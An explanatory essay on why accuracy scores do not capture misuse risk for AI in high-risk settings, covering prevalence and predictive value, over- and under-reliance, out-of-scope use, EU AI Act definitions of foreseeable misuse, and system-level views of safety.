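# Evaluating how AI systems may be misused in high-risk applications: why model performance is not enough

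## What an accuracy score measures and what it leaves out

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help doctors read scans, banks decide on loans and cars brake for pedestrians. Errors in this work can ruin a person's health or livelihood, so developers test the systems before releasing them. Most of this testing measures algorithmic performance, meaning how well a model's outputs match the right answers on a collection of test cases. Someone evaluating misuse instead identifies how people might use the system harmfully, and estimates how likely that is and how much damage would follow. People might trust the system too much, give it a task it wasn't designed for, or deliberately use it to cause harm. A model with an excellent score can still do harm in any of these ways.

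### How developers test a model

A model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a recording of a heartbeat, and returns an output, such as the probability of a disease. Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set, then compare versions and adjust settings on the validation set. They keep the test set back until the end, because a model can do very well on the examples used to develop it and badly on new ones.

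Apple (2025) described this process for a watch feature that uses an optical pulse sensor to warn wearers of possible high blood pressure (hypertension). The company used labelled data from 3,216 people for training, 3,878 for validation and 2,236 for testing. It then froze the algorithm and ran a separate study on people with no diagnosis of hypertension, who wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure twice a day with an arm cuff. Of the 1,863 who supplied enough data, 585 had hypertension according to the cuff readings and 1,278 did not. The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension and did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 without it.

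The usual measures all come from counts like these. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 241 of 585, or 41.2%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 92.3%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 76%. A watch that never alerted anyone would have reached 69% on the same people, so accuracy can mean little when one answer is much more common than the other.

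Most models return a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive. Lowering the threshold detects more people who are ill but also flags more healthy people by mistake. Apple chose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare but misses more than half of the people with hypertension.

Two further measures, discrimination and calibration, assess a model's probabilities without applying a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher probabilities to people with the condition than to people without it. It is commonly measured by the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a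 random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91 on 894 women. Calibration is the agreement between the model's probabilities and what happens, so that about 20% of patients with an estimated risk of 20% turn out to have the disease. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would be given a risk of about 1% and advised against advanced surgery.

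Even when a model has good discrimination and calibration, doctors must still decide how high a predicted risk justifies an advanced operation. With ADNEX, they often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries have proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Statistical scores cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless operation. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that these two qualities alone cannot show that a model should guide treatment.

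For language models, developers more often report a benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of tasks that lets people compare models. Here too, what counts as good enough depends on the use. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of BLEU, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how close it is to a human one. A German standards roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

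A single accuracy score also doesn't show which way the errors go. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model tools that sort emergency patients into five levels of urgency, using 10,030 hospital cases. The more accurate tool matched the reference level in 57.5% of cases, and the other in 42.8%. The dangerous error is rating a patient as less urgent than they are, which the more accurate tool did in 13.1% of cases and the other in 29.8%. Among the most urgent patients, however, the more accurate tool rated 67.1% too low, nearly always by one level. The less accurate tool placed 45.1% of them at the middle level or below.

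### From the model to its use

A model affects people only as part of a system, which is the product the developer has built around it, and through a deployment, which is that product in use in a given place, by given people, under given rules. In the watch, the model turns pulse signals into risk scores. The system adds a filter for sleep, a 30-day average, the threshold, the wording of the alert and a notice during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get an alert. The deployment includes the wearer, who may see a doctor after an alert or may dismiss it. Poretschkin and colleagues make finer distinctions for technical audits. In their scheme, a pedestrian detector and the software that checks its outputs form one application within a larger system, the car, and the route planner is outside that application.

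Different people are responsible for these layers. When a bank scores loan applicants with bought-in software, the firm that developed and sells the software is the provider, and the bank, which uses it in its work, is the deployer. The loan officer who reads the score is the user, and the applicant, who may never see it, is the affected person. The provider normally runs the model tests but controls little of what the bank does afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies. This definition already goes somewhat beyond test-set results.

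In safety work, a hazard is something that can cause harm, and harm is the injury or loss itself. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. If a car's detector tends to miss pedestrians at dusk, that tendency is the hazard and a broken leg is the harm. The risk depends on how often the detector misses somebody in the road when no driver is ready to brake, and on how badly people are hurt. A rare fatal failure may therefore matter more than frequent minor ones.

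An application is high-risk when errors or misuse can seriously harm health, safety, livelihood or basic rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples from all three fields above: AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and safety components in transport. The legal category has its own boundaries, and its rules start to apply in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Even in law, much depends on what people do with the output. For example, the European Commission classes a system that invites people to preventive screening, such as mammography, as high-risk if it also judges who is eligible. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside that heading.

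### One test, two populations

Suppose a specialist clinic has a diagnostic tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. One patient in five at the clinic has the disease, a prevalence of 20%. A health service then decides to screen the general public with the same tool, and among the public only one person in a hundred is ill. For 10,000 people in each setting, the results are these:

| | Clinic (20% ill) | Mass screening (1% ill) |
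|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a positive result | 1,800 | 90 |
| Ill, with a negative result | 200 | 10 |
| Healthy, with a positive result | 800 | 990 |
| Healthy, with a negative result | 7,200 | 8,910 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of positive results that are true | 69% | 8% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns because the tool is right about nine in ten of the ill and nine in ten of the healthy, whatever the mix. But a positive result is much more likely to be correct in the clinic, where 1,800 of 2,600 positives are true, than in the screening programme, where 90 of 1,080 are. The other 990 people who test positive in the screening programme are healthy. A tool that classified everyone as healthy would be 99% accurate in that programme but would miss everyone who is ill.

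Statisticians call the share in the last row the positive predictive value, or precision. It follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When a disease is rare, most people who test positive may be healthy. The tool can still be useful, because a positive result raises a person's chance of being ill from 1% to 8%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.1%. A programme that follows each positive with a cheap and safe second test may therefore be well worth having. The danger is that when the tool is moved from a clinic to a population where the disease is rare, doctors will go on reading a positive as strong evidence of disease.

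Published cases show drops of this size. Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026), in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, reanalysed the results of an algorithm that looks for a tendency to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in heart traces that appear normal. In the original study of more than 180,000 patients, sensitivity was 79% and specificity 79.5%. Of these patients, 8.4% had the condition, so about 26% of positives were true. Among ordinary 50-year-olds, of whom about 0.5% have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only 1.9% of positives were true, or four out of 208 for every 1,000 people tested. Haverkamp and colleagues worry less about immediate drug treatment, for which guidelines require a recorded arrhythmia, than about anxiety and further tests, some of them invasive.

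Those figures for 50-year-olds are calculated, but Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* by changing the mix of a real test set. Eleven teams submitted models to find early neoplasia, abnormal growth that can become cancer, in images of the oesophagus. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, 32% of the images the best model flagged were actually abnormal on the full test set, where roughly one image in eight was abnormal. The organisers then resampled the images to one abnormal for every 100 normal, the ratio they expect in routine check-ups, and the figure fell to 3.5%. Another team had reported 97% accuracy on its own held-out images, but its model had missed about a third of the abnormal ones, and labelling every image normal would have scored about 95%.

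The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports on a detector applied to data from three kinds of US economic announcement. In two of the data sets, where true cases made up 100% and 82% of the items, its precision averaged about 95%. (When every item is a true case, every positive is correct.) In the third, true cases made up 10.5% of the items, and precision was 18.3%. The formula above, with the detector's error rates and the right prevalence, predicts 17.7%. This is a good reason to test models carefully, because anyone who has measured those error rates and knows the new prevalence can predict the drop in precision before it causes harm.

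The forecast depends, however, on sensitivity and specificity staying the same in the new setting. According to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), they do so only if the people tested remain similar in characteristics such as age, sex, ancestry and stage of disease. These characteristics often differ. Apple found that its watch had a sensitivity of 53.7% for the more severe stage of hypertension and 29.6% for the milder one, so a population with mostly mild cases would get fewer useful alerts than the overall sensitivity of 41.2% suggests.

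The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) reports that, in the US population, an alert would raise the probability of hypertension from 14% to 47% for an adult under 30 and from 45% to 81% for someone 60 or over. Applying Apple's overall sensitivity and specificity to every age group gives the same figures. Since Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, the true gap between young and old in the probability after an alert may be narrower.

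The absence of an alert is the greater worry. An older wearer who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of hypertension, and the researchers caution that some people may feel reassured and skip a proper cuff measurement. Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence are not enough to predict how many will, because that depends on what wearers believe the watch does, how they interpret the notice at set-up, and whether they were going to see a doctor anyway.

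An accuracy score measures how a model performs under stated conditions, which its users may change without noticing. The clinic's tool was still 90% accurate after the health service moved it, and nobody involved meant any harm. Evaluators need a way to assess what happens when the conditions of use differ from those the testers assumed.

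## What counts as misuse

Safety engineers and regulators use "misuse" more broadly than most people, for whom the word suggests bad intentions. Suppose a health service takes a diagnostic tool from a specialist clinic and screens the public with it to find disease early. If the tool's maker intended it only for patients referred by a doctor, a safety engineer would call this misuse. Evaluators who look only for malicious users will miss such cases. But if they call every bad outcome misuse, they will blame users for faults in the product.

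### Relying too much or too little

In 1997, the researchers Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They defined use as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off, and misuse as relying on it too much, which can lead operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. How well operators monitor automation depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how clearly it displays its current state.

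Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation, and Parasuraman and Riley trace it largely to false alarms. The person who sets an alarm's threshold must trade false alarms against missed events, and often overlooks how rare the event is. In a screening programme for a rare disease, staff spend most of their time clearing healthy people and may stop taking positive results seriously, even when they are right.

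Parasuraman and Riley use the word "abuse" for a fault of designers and managers, which is to automate a function or introduce the automation without due regard for how it affects the people who work with it. Operators are then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Suppose a hospital buys a scan-reading tool, dismisses half its radiologists and asks the rest to confirm the tool's findings at twice the old speed. If the radiologists begin to approve results without reading them, they are misusing the tool in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but the managers' abuse caused that misuse.

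*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. According to *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), researchers have found that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

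The plainer names for these failures are over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output, or leaving the system unsupervised, when one should have checked it or stepped in. Under-reliance means ignoring or overriding an output that was right. A doctor who skips a check she should make is over-relying even if the output is correct and nobody is harmed. She often cannot know at the time whether an output is right, so she may override a correct warning for a good reason. A single override therefore proves little, and evaluators learn more by comparing how often people override correct outputs with how often they override wrong ones.

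### Wrong task, wrong aim or faulty machine

People can also supervise a system carefully but still use it for the wrong thing. Out-of-scope use means using a system for a task, population or setting for which nobody designed or tested it. Deliberate misuse means using it to cause harm or gain by wrongdoing. If every alternative looks worse, a doctor may knowingly try a device on a kind of patient the maker excluded. That use is out of scope, but it is not deliberate misuse because the doctor does not aim to cause harm or gain by wrongdoing.

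A single diagnostic tool can go wrong in all these ways, and in two others that have nothing to do with its users:

| What happens | What to call it |
|---|---|
| A software fault makes the tool return "negative" for every scan | Malfunction |
| The tool misses a tumour, as it does for one in ten patients who have one | Ordinary error, within the stated sensitivity |
| Clinic rules require a doctor to look at every scan, and she signs off a negative result without looking | Over-reliance |
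| A doctor dismisses a correct positive result | Under-reliance |
| A health service screens the public with a tool tested only on referred patients | Out-of-scope use |
| A clinic owner alters scans to produce positive results and bills insurers for needless operations | Deliberate misuse |

A malfunction is a failure of the system to work as its maker specified, whereas an ordinary error occurs while the system is working as specified. The user and the machine often both contribute to an accident, though the manufacturer may be tempted to blame the user and the user to blame the machine. The Royal Majesty ran aground after its navigation system failed and the crew relied on it too much. The crew's inattention might have done no harm if the system had worked, and they could have corrected the course if they had checked the ship's position. An evaluator who records only one of these causes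 misses a way to prevent similar accidents.

Over-reliance mostly does harm when the system is wrong, so a better model reduces that harm if people's habits stay the same. Out-of-scope use and deliberate misuse can do harm even when the model makes no errors. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) defines misapplication risk as the risk that an ideal system poses when people use it for a purpose, or in a manner, that its creators did not intend. Because the definition assumes an ideal system, it covers only the harm that could still occur if the model had no weaknesses.

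Tan and colleagues separate misapplication risk from application risk, which comes from the intended use itself. Slightly inaccurate essay-scoring software does little harm when it gives feedback on ungraded homework, but it can damage a student's future when it marks national exams. The danger is a misapplication risk if a ministry marks exams with software built for homework. If the developer sells the software for exams, the danger is an application risk, and the developer cannot call it misuse.

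Tan and colleagues' category of misuse is broader than out-of-scope use. Their main example is a driver who treats a semi-autonomous car as fully autonomous, taking their hands off the wheel or even leaving the seat, which is also over-reliance. Another is a customer who buys an image-recognition service and uses it for a kind of policing that the seller prohibits. They say the size of the risk depends on whether the organisation behind the system can prevent, detect and stop such use. A car can slow to a halt when the driver lets go of the wheel, though drivers can find ways round that. A seller can cut off a customer's access, but only after finding out what the customer is doing. Tan and colleagues expect that a company that relies on whistleblowers and journalists to report misuse will miss the vast majority of cases.

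### Errors and violations in medical device standards

Manufacturers of medical devices had to make these distinctions before most AI developers did. The international standard on the usability of such devices, IEC's *Medical devices* (2020) (IEC 62366-1), starts from a distinction between normal and abnormal use. Normal use includes both correct use and use error, so a nurse who misreads the screen and enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit is still using the device normally. Because such mistakes count as normal use, the manufacturer has to design for them and cannot dismiss them as the nurse's fault.

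Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably do more to control through the user interface. The standard's examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. The Johner Institute, which advises on medical device rules, adds the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms so that they do not distract people. The institute is puzzled that the definition mentions the manufacturer's control. But this condition keeps manufacturers from disclaiming responsibility for every deliberate shortcut, because a shortcut that a better interface would prevent is not abnormal use.

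The process in IEC 62366-1 can identify the risks of abnormal use but does not assess or reduce them. Those steps fall under ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to document reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether or not the user acts intentionally. The Johner Institute gives the example of a family that shares the lancets of a blood glucose meter although the instructions say to use each lancet only once. This is foreseeable, so the manufacturer must deal with it under ISO 14971, but it lies outside IEC 62366-1. The institute considers it not reasonably foreseeable that a surgeon would try out experimental surgery on tiny brain structures with a disposable scalpel made for general operations, and neither standard requires the manufacturer to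 consider that.

No sharp line divides foreseeable from unforeseeable behaviour. The Johner Institute judges foreseeability by probability, and adds that a manufacturer would have to treat an act as foreseeable once it has happened. Taken literally, this rule is too strict, since a freak event does not become readily predictable by occurring once. It is still useful in practice because it stops manufacturers from calling behaviour unforeseeable when customers have already reported it. The institute also warns against confusing what a manufacturer failed to anticipate with what nobody could have anticipated.

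According to Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance limits abnormal use to abuse or sabotage of a device, while IEC 62366-1 includes many other intentional acts. Both allow manufacturers to leave abnormal use out of usability testing, so under a broader definition they test less of what people actually do. The technician who silences a respirator out of irritation is not abusing or sabotaging it in the ordinary sense, so an American manufacturer might have to consider that behaviour in its tests.

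### The definitions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act borrowed the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from product safety. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, defines it in a 2013 entry as use of a product, process or service in a way the supplier did not intend, but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour. The entry reproduces the definition from the 1999 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. Article 3(13) of the AI Act has the same structure, defining the term as use that does not accord with a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

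Misuse in this sense is use outside a system's intended purpose. Under Article 3(12), on the European Commission's page of definitions, the provider sets that purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use. The provider specifies it in its instructions, technical documentation, promotional and sales materials, and statements. A sales brochure can therefore widen the purpose beyond what the manual describes, and conditions of use can narrow it. If the manual for a scan-reading tool requires a radiologist to review every scan, a hospital that lets the tool work alone is using it outside its intended purpose, even if the task and the patients are the right ones.

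The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), from the international law firm White & Case, objects that the definition of misuse relies on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party sets that purpose. Article 3(12) largely answers this by naming the provider. The 2026 amending law repeats the point when it explains a related term, the safety function of a component. The objection is stronger when a deployer gives a system a new purpose, because the deployer may then become a provider.

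The words "may result" mean that nobody has to show that the misuse is common, that it has caused harm or that the user was careless. The AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" may also cover slightly more than the old "readily predictable", because a careful analyst can foresee behaviour that is far from obvious. However, *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, returns to the older wording and says providers should consider behaviour that is readily predictable given the characteristics and use of the particular system. A firm that makes a chatbot for patients should therefore consider how frightened people at home use chatbots. It is less clear that the firm must anticipate everything a specialist in human error could think of.

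Unlike the definition in Guide 51, Article 3(13) also refers to other systems. Suppose a hospital installs an AI agent that gathers information for doctors and can use other software. The agent sends a child's scan to a diagnostic tool meant for adults and copies the result into the child's notes. No person chose to use the tool on a child, but this would still be misuse under Article 3(13) if the tool's provider could reasonably have foreseen that agents would use it.

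The definition does not mention the user's aim, so it can include deliberate misuse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes this explicit in one case. It left the definitions of intended purpose and misuse unchanged (see the amended Article 3 on a website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute), but added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending its system to produce such material, if the system foreseeably and repeatably does so and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Any assessment of those measures has to consider foreseeable misuse, including users' foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose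 of making such material, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

For high-risk systems, the definition matters mainly in the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management. Article 9(2)(b) requires providers to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is less certain whether providers must then act on the misuse risks. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which mentions only use in accordance with the intended purpose. Read by itself, this wording would let a provider evaluate the risk of misuse without acting on it.

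Two other passages suggest the opposite. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks they have identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2, including those from misuse. Recital 65 calls for measures against risks from both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, although it does not require extra training of the system specifically to address misuse. The better reading is therefore that providers must act on misuse too, but a recital cannot override the articles of a law, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

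The Omnibus postponed these duties. According to Cooley, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit or education, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for those embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices. Legislators agreed to the delay mainly because the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

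### When a deployer changes the purpose

A hospital or bank may go beyond occasional misuse and adopt a new purpose for a system as its regular practice. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party legally becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The organisation then replaces the original provider for that specific system and takes on all the provider's obligations, including risk management.

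Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider has had to give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that violates such a prohibition therefore becomes responsible for a model it did not build, with no right to information about how the model fails.

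CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case. Microsoft's usage policy forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its general-purpose assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. One lawyer quoted in the piece calls the rule on changed purposes a "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. How serious this is depends on whether an employee acting without permission changes the purpose on the company's behalf, which Article 25 leaves open. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

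For an evaluator, whether anyone has tested the system for its new purpose matters more than who the legal provider is. The original developer has not, because it excluded that use, and the employee using the system to screen CVs probably has not either.

### Products without a single purpose

Both definitions work best for a product with one purpose. A glucose meter measures glucose, and any other use is easy to recognise. A general-purpose model can write poems, summarise contracts and comment on symptoms, and its maker may advertise it for almost anything. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a European think tank, notes that intended purpose and risk class are harder to discern for such models and for AI agents. Performance under the Act means how well a system serves its intended purpose, so it is also hard to say what a good test score would be for a system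 without a definite purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose treating high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude such uses if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

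The draft prevents a provider from selling a product for everything and then calling each harmful use misuse. However, it also makes the boundary between intended use and misuse depend on the provider's publicity. In the Copilot example, if Microsoft forbids CV screening in its policy and never mentions recruitment elsewhere, the company that screens CVs has changed the product's purpose and may become the provider. But if Microsoft's advertisements showed a manager ranking applicants with Copilot, the same screening would be part of the intended purpose and the company would be an ordinary deployer. Because the employee, the software and the rejected applicants are the same in both cases, an evaluator estimating how likely the harm is should study what people do with the product, and consult the marketing only to determine who has to act.

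### Three hard cases

The definitions are easiest to test on ordinary people acting for understandable reasons. A woman with chest pain asks a general chatbot whether she should worry. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026), hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT for health advice, and OpenAI opened a dedicated space for them in July 2026. When a chatbot's maker invites health questions, asking one is hardly misuse, even if the small print rules out diagnosis. The woman also has none of a deployer's duties under the AI Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The provider has the duties in Article 9 only if the chatbot counts as high-risk in law.

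Suppose a chatbot offered for checking symptoms tells a woman that her chest pain is probably a strained muscle, and she stays at home with a heart attack. The system has made an error, but she used it as its maker invited people to. Calling this over-reliance requires showing that she should have checked the answer. A layperson would check by seeing a doctor, and she was using the chatbot to decide whether to see one. Blaming her would be fairer if the chatbot had told her to call an ambulance if the pain spread to her arm and she ignored this when it did, but then she would have relied on the chatbot too little.

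The second case is a nurse in a crowded emergency department. A tool suggests how urgent each patient is, and hospital rules require her to take the patient's pulse and blood pressure before she accepts the suggestion. With thirty people waiting, she skips the measurements for patients the tool rates as low-risk. She is over-relying on the tool even if she seriously doubts it and skips the measurements only because she has no time. Her reason matters for the remedy, because a training course on the limits of AI would teach her nothing new if she already has these doubts.

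IEC 62366-1 would class the nurse's deliberate omission of the check as abnormal use only if the manufacturer could do nothing more through the interface to prevent it. Here it could, for example by having the tool withhold its suggestion until she enters the measurements. Under ISO 14971 the omission would be foreseeable misuse, because hurried staff readily skip steps. The hospital may also have committed what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, if it introduced the tool to move the queue faster and never asked how nurses would find time for the check.

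In the third case, a lender buys a score that predicts which customers will respond to an advertisement, and later uses it to decide who gets a loan. The score still predicts responses to advertisements as well as it did before, but using it for loans is out-of-scope use. Lending decisions are a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the lender would probably become the provider under Article 25. Bank supervisors have their own guidance on such reuse.

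The Act leaves a gap when someone reuses a high-risk system for a different high-risk purpose. Suppose an employer uses an unaltered credit score to choose between job applicants. The rule on changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that were not high-risk before. The rule on high-risk systems requires a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change to the system, and the employer has changed only what the score is used to decide. On a strict reading, the employer remains a deployer. Article 26 would still oblige it to follow the provider's instructions, but the Act would not clearly require anyone to assess the score for hiring. An evaluator should still treat this as out-of-scope use, because a score's ability to predict loan repayment is not evidence that it can predict job performance.

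### Who gets the blame

Some critics object to the word misuse itself, because it directs attention to the user. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She argued that public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the automation and instruments that had confused them.

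The legal definitions strengthen this objection because the provider writes the intended purpose. The more narrowly a provider describes its product, the more customer uses count as misuse. If a manual requires a doctor to verify every output, each unverified output counts as the doctor's failing, even if the provider sells the product on the time it saves. Similarly, if a patient dies in the emergency department, an investigator will find that the nurse broke a written rule.

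Defenders of the term can reply that makers are partly responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. In product safety, it matters whether the maker could have predicted that users would break the rules, whereas in ordinary argument, showing that they broke them often ends the discussion. If hurried nurses predictably skip a check, the manufacturer has to treat that as part of how its product is used, much as a car manufacturer has to assume that some drivers will speed. ISO 14971 and Article 9(2)(b) of the AI Act both take this approach. The new ban on intimate images goes further, since it can hold a provider to account for what malicious strangers foreseeably do with its system.

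This is a good reply to the objection in principle, but the duties have limits. Article 9(3) restricts the provider's risk management to risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which excludes the hospital's staffing. Under Recital 65, providers should also describe foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks in the instructions for use. Deployers need these warnings, but a provider can also cite them when a user ignores them, which is how a crumple zone forms. Article 9(5) partly counters this by requiring providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and not through instructions alone.

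Evaluators can use the term "misuse" without assigning the blame it often implies. In the emergency department, the nurse could have taken the measurements, the hospital could have put a second nurse on the shift, and the manufacturer could have designed the tool to require the measurements. A report that records only the nurse's omission leads to a reprimand but leaves the next nurse with the same queue.

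## Why misuse risk cannot be read off the model alone

Suppose two hospitals buy the same triage tool. Nurses at the first have time to take the required measurements, while nurses at the second have thirty people waiting and skip them. A wrong suggestion is more likely to harm a patient at the second hospital, but the tool would get the same score on the same test set at both, so nobody could tell from the score which hospital has the greater problem.

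Harm from misuse depends on who uses a system, what they use it for, and which checks could stop its output from leading to harm. These factors can change while the model stays the same, and tests of the model leave them out or hold them fixed. Evaluators therefore cannot determine how great the risk of misuse is from model tests alone. Model tests can still be informative, and for some kinds of misuse an evaluator may need little else.

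### What a model never gets to see

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or file. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email may mention only an urgent deadline and an attachment, and an honest colleague could send the same email. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

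Whether the email does damage depends on the recipient and on the defences around the inbox. Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners and blacklists of web addresses the best protection, whoever or whatever wrote the message. They make a similar point about disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a truthful model to summarise real news stories, then add the misleading context himself.

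Their third example, biological weapons, is less convincing now. They argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard part was the practical work, such as obtaining materials and keeping cell cultures alive. Models have become far more capable since then, and one that could coach a novice through the laboratory work would remove some of those obstacles. The email example does not depend on models being weak. An AI agent that writes both the email and the malicious web page has the context that a model writing only the email lacks, but an attacker can split the two jobs between separate accounts.

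Safety engineers have a more general version of this argument. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) explains that these engineers treat safety as an emergent property, arising from the interaction of technical, human and organisational parts. Harm can follow even when every part functions as intended. In the crowded hospital, patients may be harmed even though the tool makes no more errors than its manual states and the nurses clear the queue as fast as their managers asked.

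### The judge and the risk score

Computer scientists learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it, because code written that way is easier to reuse. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes several traps that this habit creates for people trying to build fair software.

They call one of them the framing trap, which is the failure to model the whole system to which a standard such as fairness is supposed to apply. Their example is a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court hearing. Its developer might guarantee that, with certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below a stated limit. But judges receive the score as a recommendation, which they do not consistently follow. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two racial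 groups. If judges accept every recommendation in one group but override a quarter of the recommendations to release in the other, they release 60% of the first group and 45% of the second. The guarantee still holds for the recommendations, but it does not cover the judges' decisions, which are what matter to defendants.

The portability trap is the failure to understand that a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Machine learning makes this mistake easy because, to a programmer, predicting who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee is the same task of sorting cases into two classes. But the consequences of an error are very different. If a CV filter wrongly passes a candidate, the employer conducts one unnecessary interview, whereas a court that trusts a false alarm may keep someone in jail. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two court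 districts may differ too much to share a tool.

Some of these differences are easy to handle. If only the prevalence of a disease changes, for example, an evaluator can calculate the effect from the original test results. Selbst and colleagues accept that technical methods for adapting models make them portable to a limited degree, but these methods represent a new setting only as a shift in the data's statistics. The data don't show whether an interview follows the CV filter or whether the judge trusts the score.

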